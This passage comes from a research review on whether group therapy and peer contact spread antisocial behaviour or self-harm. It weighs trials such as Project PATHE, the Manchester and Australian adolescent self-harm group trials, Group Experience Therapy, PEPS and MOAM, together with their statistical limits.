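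Gottfredson's early work is harder to dismiss, and Weiss and colleagues do not discuss it. In the early 1980s she evaluated Project PATHE, which offered counselling and tutoring to at-risk students in seven schools in Charleston, South Carolina. She randomly assigned 1,161 students to receive this help or not. Specialists took the treated students out of class in small groups about twice a month. These students did better academically, and 76% of the twelfth-graders among them graduated, compared with 42% of the untreated twelfth-graders. But in six of the seven schools, the treated students had higher levels of problem behaviour than the untreated students. Across all the schools, only drug involvement differed significantly among the seven measures of problem behaviour, and it was worse in the treated group.

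Most of that difference came from one school, where treated students' drug use was about half a standard deviation higher than the controls' and 30% of treated students left, compared with 17% of controls. Students there also had the fewest contacts with the specialists, an average of eight, and Gottfredson found it hard to imagine how so little counselling could have done this. The school's specialists could not state the principles meant to guide their work and seemed to follow their own theories. She suspected deviancy training in the small groups but had no measure of it.

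A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can show whether such cases are typical. Researchers put each result on a common scale, called an effect size, by dividing the difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated people by the standard deviation. An effect size of 0.5 means that treated people did better by half a standard deviation, and a negative effect size means they did worse.

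Supporters of the harm hypothesis had pointed to a 1992 meta-analysis by Mark Lipsey, in which 29% of delinquency treatments had negative effects. Weiss and colleagues answer that trials of an effective treatment can easily produce that many negative results. Lipsey's average effect was between 0.10 and 0.20. If the true effect is 0.15 and each trial has about 55 participants, around 29% of trials will come out negative by chance alone. Larger trials would come out negative less often, so chance might not explain all of Lipsey's negative results. But the treatments that did badly on average were vocational training and attempts to frighten delinquents into behaving, while group counselling had a positive effect.

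Ang and Hughes (2002) pooled 38 studies of social skills training for antisocial young people. The average effect was 0.55 in groups where everyone was antisocial and 0.70 in the other treatments, a significant difference that they took as a sign of deviancy training. The other treatments were four mixed groups, which averaged 0.60, and five individual treatments, which averaged 0.78. The difference between all-antisocial and mixed groups, which is the most direct test of deviancy training, was therefore only 0.05. Nearly all of the gap was between groups and individual treatment. Weiss and colleagues had already found that groups tend to do less well than individual treatment for other childhood problems too, perhaps because each child gets less of the therapist's time.

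### How Weiss and colleagues built their 18 tests

For their own analysis, they updated an existing collection of child therapy trials and kept those that treated aggression, delinquency or similar problems in at least 20 young people. This left 66 studies with 115 treatments, 53% of which involved a peer group. For each treatment they recorded whether the group was all antisocial or mixed, how many children and adults were in it, and how long it lasted.

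"Iatrogenic" might mean that groups reduce the benefit of a treatment or that they make people worse, so they tested for both. They compared effect sizes in one kind of test and how often the effect was negative in the other, giving more weight to larger studies.

Treatments with a peer group had an average effect of 0.79, not significantly different from the 0.68 for those without. The chance of a negative effect was significantly lower with a peer group (8%) than without one (12%). The researchers also tested whether groups did worse under the conditions that Dishion and others had named. The length of treatment, its type, the kind of misbehaviour, the proportion of boys and having only antisocial members made no difference.

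Of 18 tests, 17 did not support the hypothesis that group treatment causes harm, and the exception was marginal. In treatments with a peer group, a negative effect was most likely at age 11, close to the early adolescent years that Dishion had picked out, while in other treatments it was most likely between ages 8 and 9. This result faded when only studies with at least 50 participants were included.

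They made that last check because researchers often leave disappointing trials unpublished, a problem known as publication bias. The pattern of results suggested that this had happened here, so the true effects are probably smaller than 0.79 and 0.68. The bias would distort the comparison between the two only if researchers had left failed group treatments unpublished more often than failed individual ones.

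For the test most favourable to Dishion's hypothesis, Weiss and colleagues picked out groups of 10- to 14-year-olds in which everyone was antisocial and in treatment for delinquency or aggression. The average effect in these groups was 0.52, compared with 0.79 elsewhere. They report that the gap was not significant, but only 11 treatments met the conditions, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. An effect of 0.52 is still a substantial benefit, so these groups did not make the average member worse, though they may have helped less than they could have.

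The 17 results have two other limits. First, the young people were not randomly assigned to group or individual treatment, and the trials being compared differed in many other ways. Second, 87% of the group treatments taught specific skills by behavioural methods, usually with about one adult for every three or four children, so we can learn a lot from the tests about well-staffed skills groups but very little about loosely run ones.

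### The argument about dose

Weiss and colleagues also give a general reason to doubt that treatment groups do much harm. Most teenagers sent to a group for delinquency already have delinquent friends or soon will. They spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, which is about 37 hours a week for someone awake 16 hours a day. A weekly 90-minute session would add about 4% to that time. An adult is also likely to interrupt harmful talk during a session, but adults rarely do so on a street corner.

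Weiss and colleagues address the objection that if 90 minutes a week is too little to harm anyone, it should also be too little to help. They reply that teenagers get the helpful parts of therapy nowhere else, while they can hear a friend laugh at a story about shoplifting any day of the week.

The reply works for teenagers who already have delinquent friends. Suppose one teenager hears ten hours a week of approving talk about rule-breaking, and another hears half an hour. If the therapist fails to catch 15 minutes of such talk in the group, the first hears 2.5% more and the second 50% more. Weiss and colleagues accept that any harm would most likely fall on young people like the second, such as those rejected by ordinary classmates but still without delinquent friends. They might meet each other in the group and stay friends outside it. This is close to what Poulin and colleagues found among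 participants with little initial delinquency. Weiss and colleagues still doubt that it matters much, because young people at risk would probably have met such friends anyway.

Some minutes with peers also matter more than others. An adult in the room gives teenagers someone to defy, and open defiance may impress their peers more than boasting in private. Weiss and colleagues raise this possibility and say that nobody had compared how strongly peers reward each other inside and outside therapy. The school in Charleston with the fewest sessions had the worst results, which is a reason not to consider hours alone.

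Even if Weiss and colleagues are right about treatment groups, their argument offers little reassurance about unsupervised ones. They call the evidence for deviancy training in general "convincing" and doubt only that treatment sessions add much to what happens elsewhere, partly because adults step in during sessions. A person who spends two hours a day on a companion forum is there for 14 hours a week, more than nine times as long as a weekly therapy session, and there may be no one whose job is to step in.

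Gottfredson takes deviancy training seriously as a danger in programmes but is cautious about the evidence for it. She wrote in 2010 that all research on it so far was correlational, and she proposed an experiment to test for it. Some group leaders would let young people talk freely about drugs and delinquency and show approval. Others would teach the same material but discourage such talk. Researchers would then compare how the young people in each group behaved.

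### Mixed groups and all-antisocial groups

If antisocial teenagers teach each other to misbehave, adding well-behaved ones to the group should weaken the effect. Mager and colleagues tested this in four middle schools in Lexington, Kentucky. They took 65 students with conduct problems, aged about 12 or 13, and randomly assigned 25 to groups of only such students. The other 40 joined groups in which well-behaved students outnumbered them two to one. All the groups had the same lessons in solving social problems, once a week for 9 to 12 weeks. Two graduate students led each group, with clear rules and a behaviour goal for every session.

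Students in the all-antisocial groups improved more than those in the mixed groups, the opposite of what Mager and colleagues expected. Parents' ratings of problem behaviour fell from 22.4 to 15.0 in the all-antisocial groups and from 23.4 to 19.6 in the mixed groups. Teachers saw a clear improvement only in the all-antisocial groups, where students also took part more and complimented each other more.

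Observers rated how often students gave or received approval for bad behaviour, and saw more of this approval in the mixed groups. Statistically, it accounted for part of those groups' worse results. The trial therefore supports Dishion's claim that approval for bad behaviour goes with worse outcomes, but contradicts the claim that such approval flourishes when everyone is antisocial. Mager and colleagues suggest that leaders may have paid more attention to the well-behaved students, who were easier to teach, and that the others gave up on the lesson and turned to each other for approval.

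This is one small trial with only four all-antisocial groups. Those groups averaged about six students, against nine or ten in the mixed groups, so each student may have had more supervision. Worse behaviour could also have led to more approval, rather than the reverse, because it gave friends more to laugh at. Six months later the two kinds of group no longer differed reliably, and the order of the parents' scores had reversed, at 17.6 for the all-antisocial groups and 15.1 for the mixed ones. There was no untreated group, so the trial cannot show whether either kind was better than no treatment.

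An older and larger experiment, published by Feldman and colleagues in 1983, had the opposite result. They placed 263 boys with conduct problems in St. Louis either in groups of similar boys or as the only such boy in an ordinary group. The groups met at a community centre for two or three hours a week over about a school year. Boys in the ordinary groups behaved better in the sessions. They also said their behaviour elsewhere had improved, while boys in the all-antisocial groups said theirs had got worse. Results were worst in all-antisocial groups with inexperienced leaders.

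The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The St. Louis groups were activity groups, and their leaders had little training in treatment techniques. Most of the evidence came from the boys' own reports and observers' ratings, without confirmation from parents or teachers. A single troubled boy among a dozen others also has nobody to form a faction with, whereas each mixed group in Lexington had a few troubled members. Together, the experiments suggest that a group of antisocial teenagers can go well when its leaders have a plan and enforce rules, and may go badly when they don't.

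### Structure in after-school programmes

Gottfredson's team looked at this more closely in the after-school programme where they had recorded deviancy training. *Structure and deviancy training in after-school programs* (Rorie, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2011) reports what observers saw in 398 activities at five middle schools. The students were about 12 years old and mostly from poor families. Any student at those schools could sign up, so they were not a group of known delinquents.

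For each five-minute period, observers recorded whether anyone had been violent or defiant, how others responded, and how clear it was from the activity what students should be doing. They scored each response 1 if approving, 2 if neutral and 3 if disapproving. Other students' responses to violence, which included threats and play-fighting, averaged 1.3. The adults averaged 2.15, because they mostly ignored the violence or did not notice it. The dose argument depends on adults intervening, which their presence does not guarantee.

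Students approved of defiant or inappropriate talk more during arts and crafts (score 1.16) than during academic work (1.60). Their approval of violence did not depend reliably on the type of activity.

Violence itself was rarer when activities were more structured. Rorie and colleagues estimate that moving from a moderately to a highly structured activity would cut the chance of violent behaviour in any five-minute period from 9% to 3%. Rowdier students might have chosen the less structured activities, so the researchers also compared different moments within the same activity, with the same students and adults present. The chance of violence still fell with more structure, from 10% to 7%. The difference between activities also remained where attendance was compulsory. The researchers could not rule out that fights disrupt the structure of an activity, rather than a lack of structure leading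 to fights.

All this approval did not measurably worsen the students' behaviour overall. Gottfredson's team had randomly assigned 447 students to the programme or to a monthly recreational event, and after a year the two groups had similar levels of conduct problems. Students attended only 36 of 96 days on average, which may have been too little for either the lessons or the antisocial peers to have much effect. Gottfredson describes four earlier studies of after-school programmes that measured misconduct. Two found that it decreased and two found that it increased. The programmes in the latter two studies were large and had a lot of unstructured time. One was the largest in the United States and offered homework help and recreation to about 60 students a day at each centre. Its middle-school participants were more likely to say they had used or sold drugs.

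Gottfredson cites a 2007 manuscript that Dishion wrote with Hallfors and others about the adults' role in Reconnecting Youth, a prevention programme for high-risk students that had produced harmful effects. The teachers who followed the programme most faithfully encouraged deviant attitudes the most, and their students had the worst outcomes. Gottfredson's own team had seen something similar in its best group leader. When a programme asks teenagers to discuss drugs openly with an adult they like, that adult has many chances to encourage deviant attitudes unintentionally, even by smiling.

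In the after-school study, violent behaviour fell as activities became more structured, but violent talk, such as threats, rose from 10% to 17% of five-minute intervals. Rorie and colleagues suggest that a quarrel may stay verbal during homework and turn physical later, on the basketball court. Forum members can only talk, so rules that keep a discussion orderly might do little to reduce harmful talk unless someone also responds to what members say.

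## Controlled studies of group therapy and peer exposure in young people who self-harm

Friends often applaud rule-breaking but are less likely to applaud self-harm, and many people who self-harm do it mainly for relief. The trials with antisocial teenagers are therefore a poor guide to what happens when young people who self-harm meet in a group. Researchers have tested this more directly in three trials of one group therapy, a small trial of another, and an experiment with imagined friends. The researchers chose participants for their self-harm and did not require a personality disorder, although some participants had many features of BPD.

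### Three trials of the same therapy

A team in Manchester designed developmental group psychotherapy for adolescents who had repeatedly harmed themselves. *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm* (Iyengar, Snowden and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a mixture of problem-solving and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy and DBT. It began with six weekly sessions. *Professor Philip Hazell*, Scientia's profile of the psychiatrist who later tested the therapy in Australia, lists their topics as school and relationships, family problems, anger, depression and self-harm, and worries about the future. Members could then join a longer-running group for up to a year. Young people who had all harmed themselves therefore discussed self-harm together, which is the situation that worries clinicians.

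*Randomized Trial of Group Therapy for Repeated Deliberate Self-Harm in Adolescents* (Wood, Trainor and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial with 63 adolescents aged 12 to 16 who had harmed themselves at least twice within a year. The researchers randomly assigned 32 to group therapy plus routine care and 31 to routine care alone. Routine care included family sessions, counselling and sometimes medication. About 29 weeks later, interviewers spoke to 62 of the adolescents without knowing which treatment each had received. Two of the 32 in group therapy (6%) had harmed themselves at least twice more, compared with 10 of the 31 in routine care alone (32%). Those in group therapy also had better school attendance and fewer behavioural disorders, but they were no less depressed.

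Wood and colleagues estimated that the odds of repeated self-harm were 6.3 times as high without group therapy. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.4 to 28.7. Chance could easily have explained the difference if two more group members and two fewer of the others had repeated self-harm.

In 2009, Philip Hazell and his colleagues published a repeat of the trial at three sites in Australia. They randomly assigned 72 adolescents, 91% of them girls, and had results for 68. By six months, 30 of the 34 in group therapy had harmed themselves (88%), compared with 23 of the 34 in routine care (68%). Between six and twelve months, the numbers were 30 and 24, and the difference was no longer significant. Overall symptoms tended to improve slightly more in group therapy than in routine care, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the groups were generally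 bad for their members.

The apparent harm at six months is a difference of seven people between the trial's two arms. If group therapy had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or about 8% with a common correction for small samples.

The two trials also defined repeated self-harm differently. Wood and colleagues counted adolescents who had harmed themselves at least twice more, while Hazell's team counted anyone who had harmed themselves again. The Australian trial's registry entry, *An Australian randomised trial of group psychotherapy for deliberate self harm* (ISRCTN, 2005), shows that both suicidal and non-suicidal acts counted. Someone who went from harming themselves every week to doing it once in six months would count as a success in the Manchester trial and a failure in the Australian one. In principle, both results could be right if the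 groups made self-harm rarer among members who did it often but led some who would otherwise have stopped to do it once more.

Hazell and his colleagues offered other explanations. More of their participants were girls than in the Manchester trial, and they reported different kinds of self-harm. The Australian therapists, who worked in local community services, had less experience with the therapy. Scientia reports that a therapist from the Manchester trial helped oversee them and three British therapists rated videotapes of the sessions against the manual. This may have kept the content close to the original, but therapists probably need longer to learn to steer a conversation among distressed teenagers. In Feldman's experiment with antisocial boys in St. Louis, groups with inexperienced leaders had the worst results.

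Meanwhile, the Manchester researchers were running a much larger trial, reported in *Group therapy for adolescents with repeated self harm* (Green, Wood and colleagues, 2011). They randomly assigned 366 adolescents aged 12 to 17, from eight services in north-west England, half to routine care alone and half to routine care plus the groups. Routine care included no other group work. Interviewers who did not know the assignments asked how often and how severely the adolescents had harmed themselves. According to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *A two arm single blinded randomised allocation trial of a manualised group* (2009), the adolescents' own clinicians completed the same interview, in case the adolescents' accounts were unreliable.

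Adding group therapy to routine care made no detectable difference to how often adolescents self-harmed. The Mental Elf's *Adding group psychotherapy to routine care does not improve outcomes in adolescents* reports odds ratios for more frequent self-harm of 0.99 at six months (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.44) and 0.88 at a year (0.59 to 1.33), where 1 means no difference. The severity of self-harm did not differ reliably either. Total costs over the year were £21,781 per person with the groups and £15,372 without them, although chance could explain the difference.

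Both arms improved a great deal. Everyone had harmed themselves before joining the trial, but according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 80% were still doing so at six months and 60% at twelve. A therapist who saw only the group members would have had good reason to think the groups were working. The commentator suggests that routine care may have been so good that the groups could add little, or that the therapy was too brief.

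The 80% also helps in judging the Australian result. Hazell's group members did somewhat worse, at 88%, but his comparison arm did better by a wider margin, at 68%. With only 34 people in each arm, chance could have raised one figure and lowered the other.

Therapists' inexperience explains Green's result less easily than Hazell's, because the researchers who designed the therapy ran Green's trial. But the trial covered eight services, so some of the therapists may have been new to the therapy.

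### What the pooled result means

*Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (Johansson, Wilbe Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) combined the three trials, which had 501 participants. The risk difference, meaning the share of people who self-harmed with group therapy minus the share who did so without it, was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.22. For every 100 adolescents, group therapy might have kept as many as 23 from harming themselves or led as many as 22 more to do so. The review rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

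That interval is surprisingly wide, because Green's trial alone should give one of only about eight percentage points either side of the estimate. It had 183 adolescents in each arm, and about 80% of them harmed themselves. But Johansson and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials and widens the interval when their results differ. Wood's result was 26 points in favour of group therapy and Hazell's was 21 points against it, so the average effect is very uncertain.

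How much harm is still possible depends on why the trials' results differ. If they differ because of chance and different ways of counting, Green's trial should count the most, and the groups are unlikely to have raised self-harm by much more than eight points on average. If the therapy really helped in one place and harmed in another, perhaps because of the therapists, the average is little use for judging a particular group. Hazell's result might then be a sound warning about groups run by newly trained staff.

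An earlier review shows how much the pooled result depends on which trials are included. *Interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (2015), by Hawton, Witt and colleagues including Hazell, had six-month figures from only the Australian trial and Green's. In those trials combined, the odds of self-harm were 1.72 times as high with group therapy. At twelve months, with Wood's trial added, the odds were 0.80 times as high. Neither figure was statistically significant. The 2021 update, which has the same title, found no evidence of a difference at either point.

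Johansson and colleagues assumed that anyone who dropped out had not harmed themselves. They call this cautious because more people usually drop out of the comparison arm, so the assumption makes a treatment look less helpful than it is. For the same reason, it can make a treatment look more harmful than it is. Hazell's trial lost three people from routine care and one from the groups, so the assumption would widen the gap at six months from 21 points to 24.

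Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that members had no bad influence on each other. All three trials compared group therapy with no extra therapy, so their results combine any harm from the other members with any benefit from the sessions. If the problem-solving lessons kept ten in every 100 adolescents from harming themselves, but contact with the others led another ten to do it, the trials would have found no difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to teach some adolescents the same lessons one-to-one, which none of these trials did. The trials therefore offer limited reassurance about companion communities, whose members meet each other without the lessons.

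The trials also provide little information about how members affected one another. Hawton and colleagues found no data on adverse effects other than suicidal behaviour and self-harm, so there is no count of how often members upset or imitated one another.

On the other hand, the lack of benefit is not good evidence that contact with peers cancelled out a helpful treatment, because most treatments for young people who self-harm have disappointing results. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* cites a meta-analysis by Harris and colleagues in which nearly all treatments produced only non-significant reductions. In a trial of family therapy with 832 adolescents, which Johansson and colleagues also reviewed, self-harm was four percentage points more common with the therapy than without it a year later. Chance could explain that difference, and those adolescents had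 no group of peers to learn from.

### Groups within other treatments for adolescents

DBT adapted for adolescents has done better. Across three trials with 283 participants, Johansson and colleagues found a risk difference of −0.12 (confidence interval −0.22 to −0.02), which means about 12 fewer in every 100 adolescents harmed themselves. The certainty of the evidence was moderate. The trials measured self-harm differently. One counted only emergency visits and hospital stays for self-harm, and another counted only non-suicidal acts in the past four weeks.

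This treatment combines individual therapy with family work and often a skills group. The trials show that a treatment can include a group and still reduce self-harm, as DBT does in adults, but they cannot show whether the group helped, made no difference or made the rest of the treatment less effective. In the largest of these trials, 53% of the adolescents had BPD, and in a Norwegian trial 26% did, which makes them more relevant to BPD than the three Manchester-style trials.

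The skills groups differ from the Manchester groups in ways that could matter. In the Norwegian trial, as Iyengar and colleagues describe it, several families learned the skills together. Teenagers are probably less likely to swap stories about self-harm when their parents are in the room, and the parents can help them practise at home. These groups also came with individual therapy, so a teenager upset by something in the group could discuss it privately with a therapist.

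A trial of mentalization-based treatment (MBT), which trains people to understand their own and others' mental states, tests group therapy more directly. In *Efficacy of Mentalization-based group therapy for adolescents*, Griffiths, Duffy and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 53 young people in Scotland who had harmed themselves in the previous six months, offering 26 of them up to 12 group sessions on top of usual care. Experienced clinical psychologists led groups of up to ten, using worksheets, film clips and role plays about everyday conflicts.

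Self-harm fell in both arms, with no significant difference between them in self-reports or emergency visits. Four participants had a total of five adverse events, none of which the researchers considered related to the trial. This is mildly reassuring, especially as the group arm started with more severe BPD features, with 55% scoring high enough to need further assessment for BPD, compared with 15% in the other arm.

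But Griffiths and colleagues were testing whether a larger trial was feasible, and theirs was too small to detect modest benefit or harm. Five people withdrew. Of the 22 who remained in the group arm, six never attended a session, and the average was 5.3 sessions. Only half of the remaining participants completed questionnaires after treatment. The researchers replaced missing questionnaires with the person's previous answers, which makes any change harder to see. The comparison is also harder to interpret because 26% of the young people in usual care attended a seven-week skills group based on DBT.

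Johansson and colleagues combined this trial with one other trial of MBT for adolescents and found a risk difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.29. The other trial used individual and family sessions, so the combined figure does not isolate the effect of the group format.

### Imagining a friend who self-harms

In all these trials, peer contact was part of a larger treatment. Pitman, Lowther and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of peer non-suicidal self-harm*, tried to test it separately. They recruited 97 UK adults aged 18 to 25 who had harmed themselves within the past five years, excluding anyone who had been suicidal in the past month.

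Each participant named a friend they admired, a friend they felt ambivalent about and a friend whose company they enjoyed. They then imagined meeting each of the first two, in random order, and hearing that the friend had been coping with a difficult time by self-harming. The friend gave no details and was not suicidal, but seemed to have found the self-harm helpful. At the start and after each story, participants rated how certain they were that they could control future feelings of wanting to harm themselves.

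Their confidence fell by an average of 0.61 points on this ten-point scale (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.91), less than a third of the two-point change that Pitman and colleagues designed the study to detect. It fell by 0.74 points for the admired friend and 0.47 for the other. This difference fits the chat-room experiment in which boys went along more with popular peers, but Pitman and colleagues did not test whether the two figures differed reliably.

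In a final story, the third friend was also having a difficult time but was coping with the help of an app for anxious thoughts. Participants' confidence rose by 0.93 points, to 0.32 points above its starting level. Pitman and colleagues treat this as a return to the starting level because the 0.32-point difference did not meet their strict threshold for statistical significance, although it met the usual one.

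The recovery suggests that hearing about another way to cope can undo the effect of hearing about self-harm, at least for a few minutes. A group therapist could ask for such a story after someone talks about self-harm, while on a forum the next post might be about anything. However, the coping story always came last, so participants may have recovered partly because time had passed or the task was nearly over. It was also usually about a close friend. Participants rated 93% of the friends in these stories as close, compared with 26% of the friends they felt ambivalent about.

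Pitman and colleagues expected the stories to affect suggestible people more. They measured suggestibility with a questionnaire about resistance to peer influence, but the scores did not predict how far a participant's confidence fell. A therapist therefore could not use such a questionnaire to decide who is safe to put in a group. Suggestibility might still matter, perhaps more for whether someone starts to self-harm. Everyone in the study had already harmed themselves, and on average they were more suggestible than the young people in two earlier samples. The researchers also screened for personality disorder, but they used the result only as a statistical control, so the study does not show whether people with BPD are more susceptible.

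The study had no comparison group that heard a different kind of bad news. A story about a friend failing an exam or going through a break-up might have lowered participants' confidence as much. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. The only outcome measure was one self-rated question, and the study didn't track whether participants later harmed themselves. A small, brief fall in confidence might never lead to self-harm, but it might matter a good deal to someone who hears such stories every day.

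Pitman and colleagues cite an estimate that 39% of British adolescents have a friend who self-harms, rising to 77% among adolescents who self-harm. Most adolescents in a group for self-harm would therefore already know someone else who does it. Weiss and colleagues' argument about dose may hold for them too, but it applies less well to the 23% without such a friend.

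## Trials and patients' accounts of group therapy for adults with personality disorders

In most trials of group therapy for adults with personality disorders, patients improve on average, or do no worse than patients who received something else. But these trials provide little evidence about peer contagion, because researchers recorded each patient's progress and rarely studied how members affected one another. The best-known report of a group making adults worse comes from a Canadian hospital for offenders, where the programme was so extreme that the other patients' influence is only one of several possible causes of the harm.

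### Groups for borderline personality disorder

Emotion regulation group therapy is a 14-week course for women who self-harm and have features of BPD, taken alongside their usual treatment. In 2006, Gratz and Gunderson reported promising results from a first trial. *Extending research on the utility of an adjunctive emotion regulation group therapy* (2011) describes a second study, in which 23 women took the course. Self-harm fell a great deal, and 55% of the women reported none in the last two months of the group.

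PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, labels this second study a randomised trial, but all 23 women received the therapy, and the researchers only compared them before and after it. Some would probably have improved without it. In the large English trial with adolescents, self-harm became less common whether or not they attended the groups.

In *Group Experience Therapy for outpatients with Borderline Personality Disorder features*, Visintini, Roder and colleagues (2020) report a trial in Milan that compared DBT with Group Experience Therapy (GET), which their hospital developed from psychoanalytic ideas about groups. Both treatments included individual sessions, emergency telephone calls and structured groups, but GET patients spent much more time together because they attended four groups a week, while DBT patients attended one. All 95 patients had a personality disorder,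 usually BPD, and had injured themselves severely at least twice in the previous year.

| | GET | DBT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 54 | 41 |
| Groups per week | 4 | 1 |
| Average score for direct self-harm, at the start and after a year | 4.35, then 1.81 | 4.43, then 2.15 |
| Average score for suicide attempts, at the start and after a year | 1.26, then 0.27 | 1.86, then 0.37 |
| Patients who left within the year | 25 (46%) | 17 (41%) |

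The two treatments did not differ significantly on either score, whereas GET should have had worse results if self-harm spread in proportion to the time patients spent together. Fourteen of GET's 17 therapists were also still in training, although experienced clinicians supervised them every week. Inexperienced leaders had been a suspected cause of the bad results in St. Louis and Australia.

This is only a rough test of contagion, because the extra hours in GET may have helped patients enough to offset some added harm. Visintini and colleagues did not assign patients at random, although the paper's title calls the study a randomised trial. They placed each new patient in whichever arm kept the two balanced for age, sex and personality disorder traits. They calculated that they needed 196 patients, about twice as many as they had. The study also had no untreated group, and people who enter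 treatment after two severe episodes are often at a low point and would recover somewhat without treatment.

Dropout makes the results even harder to interpret. Patients left because their symptoms got worse, they lost motivation, they fell out with their therapist or they needed residential care. The reasons listed don't include trouble with other members, although a patient who left after a quarrel in the group might have cited lost motivation. Visintini and colleagues filled in missing scores by repeating each patient's last one, which assumes that patients who left neither improved nor got worse afterwards. They consider this conservative because it counts no further improvement, but it could also understate harm.

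In a much smaller Spanish study, *Effect of group psychotherapy on the annual incidence of self-harm*, Figuereo, Labad and colleagues (2021) looked back at 35 patients with BPD who had attended group therapy. They analysed only eight, excluding anyone who had not self-harmed before the therapy or had attended fewer than half the sessions. Among those eight, self-harm and suicide attempts fell from an average of 1.9 in the year before therapy to 0.5 in the year after. The exclusions would have removed the patients who matter most here, those who first self-harmed after joining the group or who left early because it upset them.

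*First do no harm* (Lawson and Farquharson, 2025) cites a 2020 review of 75 randomised trials by Storebø and colleagues, which found that DBT reduced self-harm and improved psychological functioning. Most of the trials were small and had a high risk of bias. The review also did not separate the effect of the group from that of the whole programme so, as in the adolescent trials of DBT, harm from the group could occur even if the overall result was good. Visintini and colleagues cite a trial that compared two kinds of group therapy, in which DBT skills groups did better than standard groups on depression, anxiety and anger. The kind of group evidently matters, although the standard groups may have helped less rather than caused harm.

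### How a trial can miss harm

A group's average can improve while some patients get worse. Suppose each of eight members self-harms four times a month. Seven of them cut down to once, but the eighth, encouraged by another member, goes up to eight times. The average still drops from four to just under two, which the researchers report as a success.

In Visintini and colleagues' study, scores for direct self-harm fell by an average of 0.20 points a month, but the rate varied between patients, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the rates followed a bell curve, scores rose for about one patient in eight. This is a rough extrapolation from a statistical model, not a count of patients. Some patients get worse during any treatment, and nothing in the data links these patients' decline to other group members.

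Researchers could investigate such patients individually if they recorded adverse events, but they seldom have. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) cites reviews of 39 trials of psychological treatments for ASPD and BPD. One of the 11 ASPD trials mentioned adverse events, and none of the BPD trials did. Duggan's team also examined 82 trials, covering many conditions, that Britain's National Institute for Health Research had funded. No final report on a psychological treatment mentioned an adverse event.

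Newer protocols did plan to record such events, but they often borrowed their definitions from drug research. Among the protocols for psychological treatments that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, but only a few included self-harm or distress. A trial could follow such a protocol and still not record that one patient had upset another.

Duggan's team had looked into this because of a trial that did monitor harm. The trial tested psychoeducation with problem-solving (PEPS), which gave adults with personality disorders individual sessions about their diagnosis, then group problem-solving sessions. In 2012 the trial's data monitoring committee noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among people assigned to PEPS than among those receiving usual treatment. A second committee could not rule out that PEPS was responsible, and stopped recruitment. As far as Duggan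 and colleagues knew, no UK trial of a psychological therapy had ever stopped recruiting for this reason.

By then the researchers had randomly assigned 154 people to PEPS and 152 to usual treatment, out of a planned 444. *Psychoeducation and Problem Solving (PEPS) therapy for adults with personality disorder* (McMurran, Duggan and Adams) reports that they followed up 68% of participants at 72 weeks and that PEPS did not improve social functioning.

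This is the most worrying result from a randomised trial in this population, but it is not evidence of contagion. The individual sessions might have upset people, or the problem-solving might have made them feel like failures. Staff who saw the PEPS patients regularly may also have heard about episodes that would have gone unreported in usual treatment. To attribute the extra episodes to the influence of other group members, the researchers would need to know at least whether the episodes came after the group sessions began and whether they clustered in particular groups.

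### Men with antisocial personality disorder on probation

A weekly therapy group for aggressive offenders ought to be a good place to see whether rule-breakers teach each other to break rules. *Mentalization for Offending Adult Males (MOAM)* (Fonagy, Yakeley and colleagues, 2020) sets out a trial of mentalization-based treatment for men with antisocial personality disorder who were on probation in England and Wales. For a year, men in the treatment arm attended a 75-minute group every week and an individual session every month on top of ordinary probation, while the others had ordinary probation alone. A man who attended every week would have spent about 65 hours with the other group members.

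The team published the main results in 2025. The Mental Elf's *Mentalisation-based therapy for anti-social personality disorder shows promise* reports that 313 men took part, 157 of them in the MBT arm. Interviewers who did not know which treatment a man had received asked how often and how severely he had been aggressive. At the start, the average aggression score was 158 in the MBT arm and 169 in the other. After a year, the MBT arm scored 73.5 points lower than the other (95% confidence interval 33.2 to 113.7). A year after treatment ended, the difference had shrunk to 25.4 points, which could be due to chance.

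Many of these scores are missing. According to The Mental Elf, the researchers measured about half of the MBT arm and 44% of the other arm at 12 months. *Cost-effectiveness of a mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder* (Barrett, Simes and colleagues, 2026) lists 12-month aggression scores for only 108 of the 313 men. If the angriest men in the MBT arm were the hardest to find, the treatment would look better than it was.

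Police records are less vulnerable to this problem because they do not depend on men turning up for interviews. Over three years, men in the two arms offended at the same rate (rate ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.20), so the therapy groups probably did not raise offending by more than about 20% on average. Men who attended more sessions were less likely to reoffend in the first two years, the opposite of what we would expect if the sessions taught them crime. But more motivated men may have attended more and offended less.

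In the third year, however, the MBT arm offended at 0.54 times the rate of the other arm. If the two arms were level over all three years, the MBT arm must have offended somewhat more during the first two, which include the year when the groups met. Time in custody could explain this more simply than a temporary bad influence from the groups. Among the 53 men with complete records of the services they used, those on ordinary probation spent an average of 7.0 months of the first two years in custody, compared with 4.5 months for those who also had MBT. Men in prison have fewer chances to commit the offences being counted.

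The trial also did not compare attending a group with attending none, because men on ordinary probation could attend anger management or other programmes. About a third of the 53 men in each arm said they had been to a probation group in the community.

Two trained clinicians led each MBT group of at most eight men, and supervisors rated video recordings of randomly chosen sessions every month. The men had at least 24 hours to decide whether to take part, and clinicians screened out those who seemed unable to tolerate a group. So well-staffed groups for selected volunteers probably did not increase offending much, if at all. The result could be different for unselected men left to run their own sessions.

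### The Canadian therapeutic community

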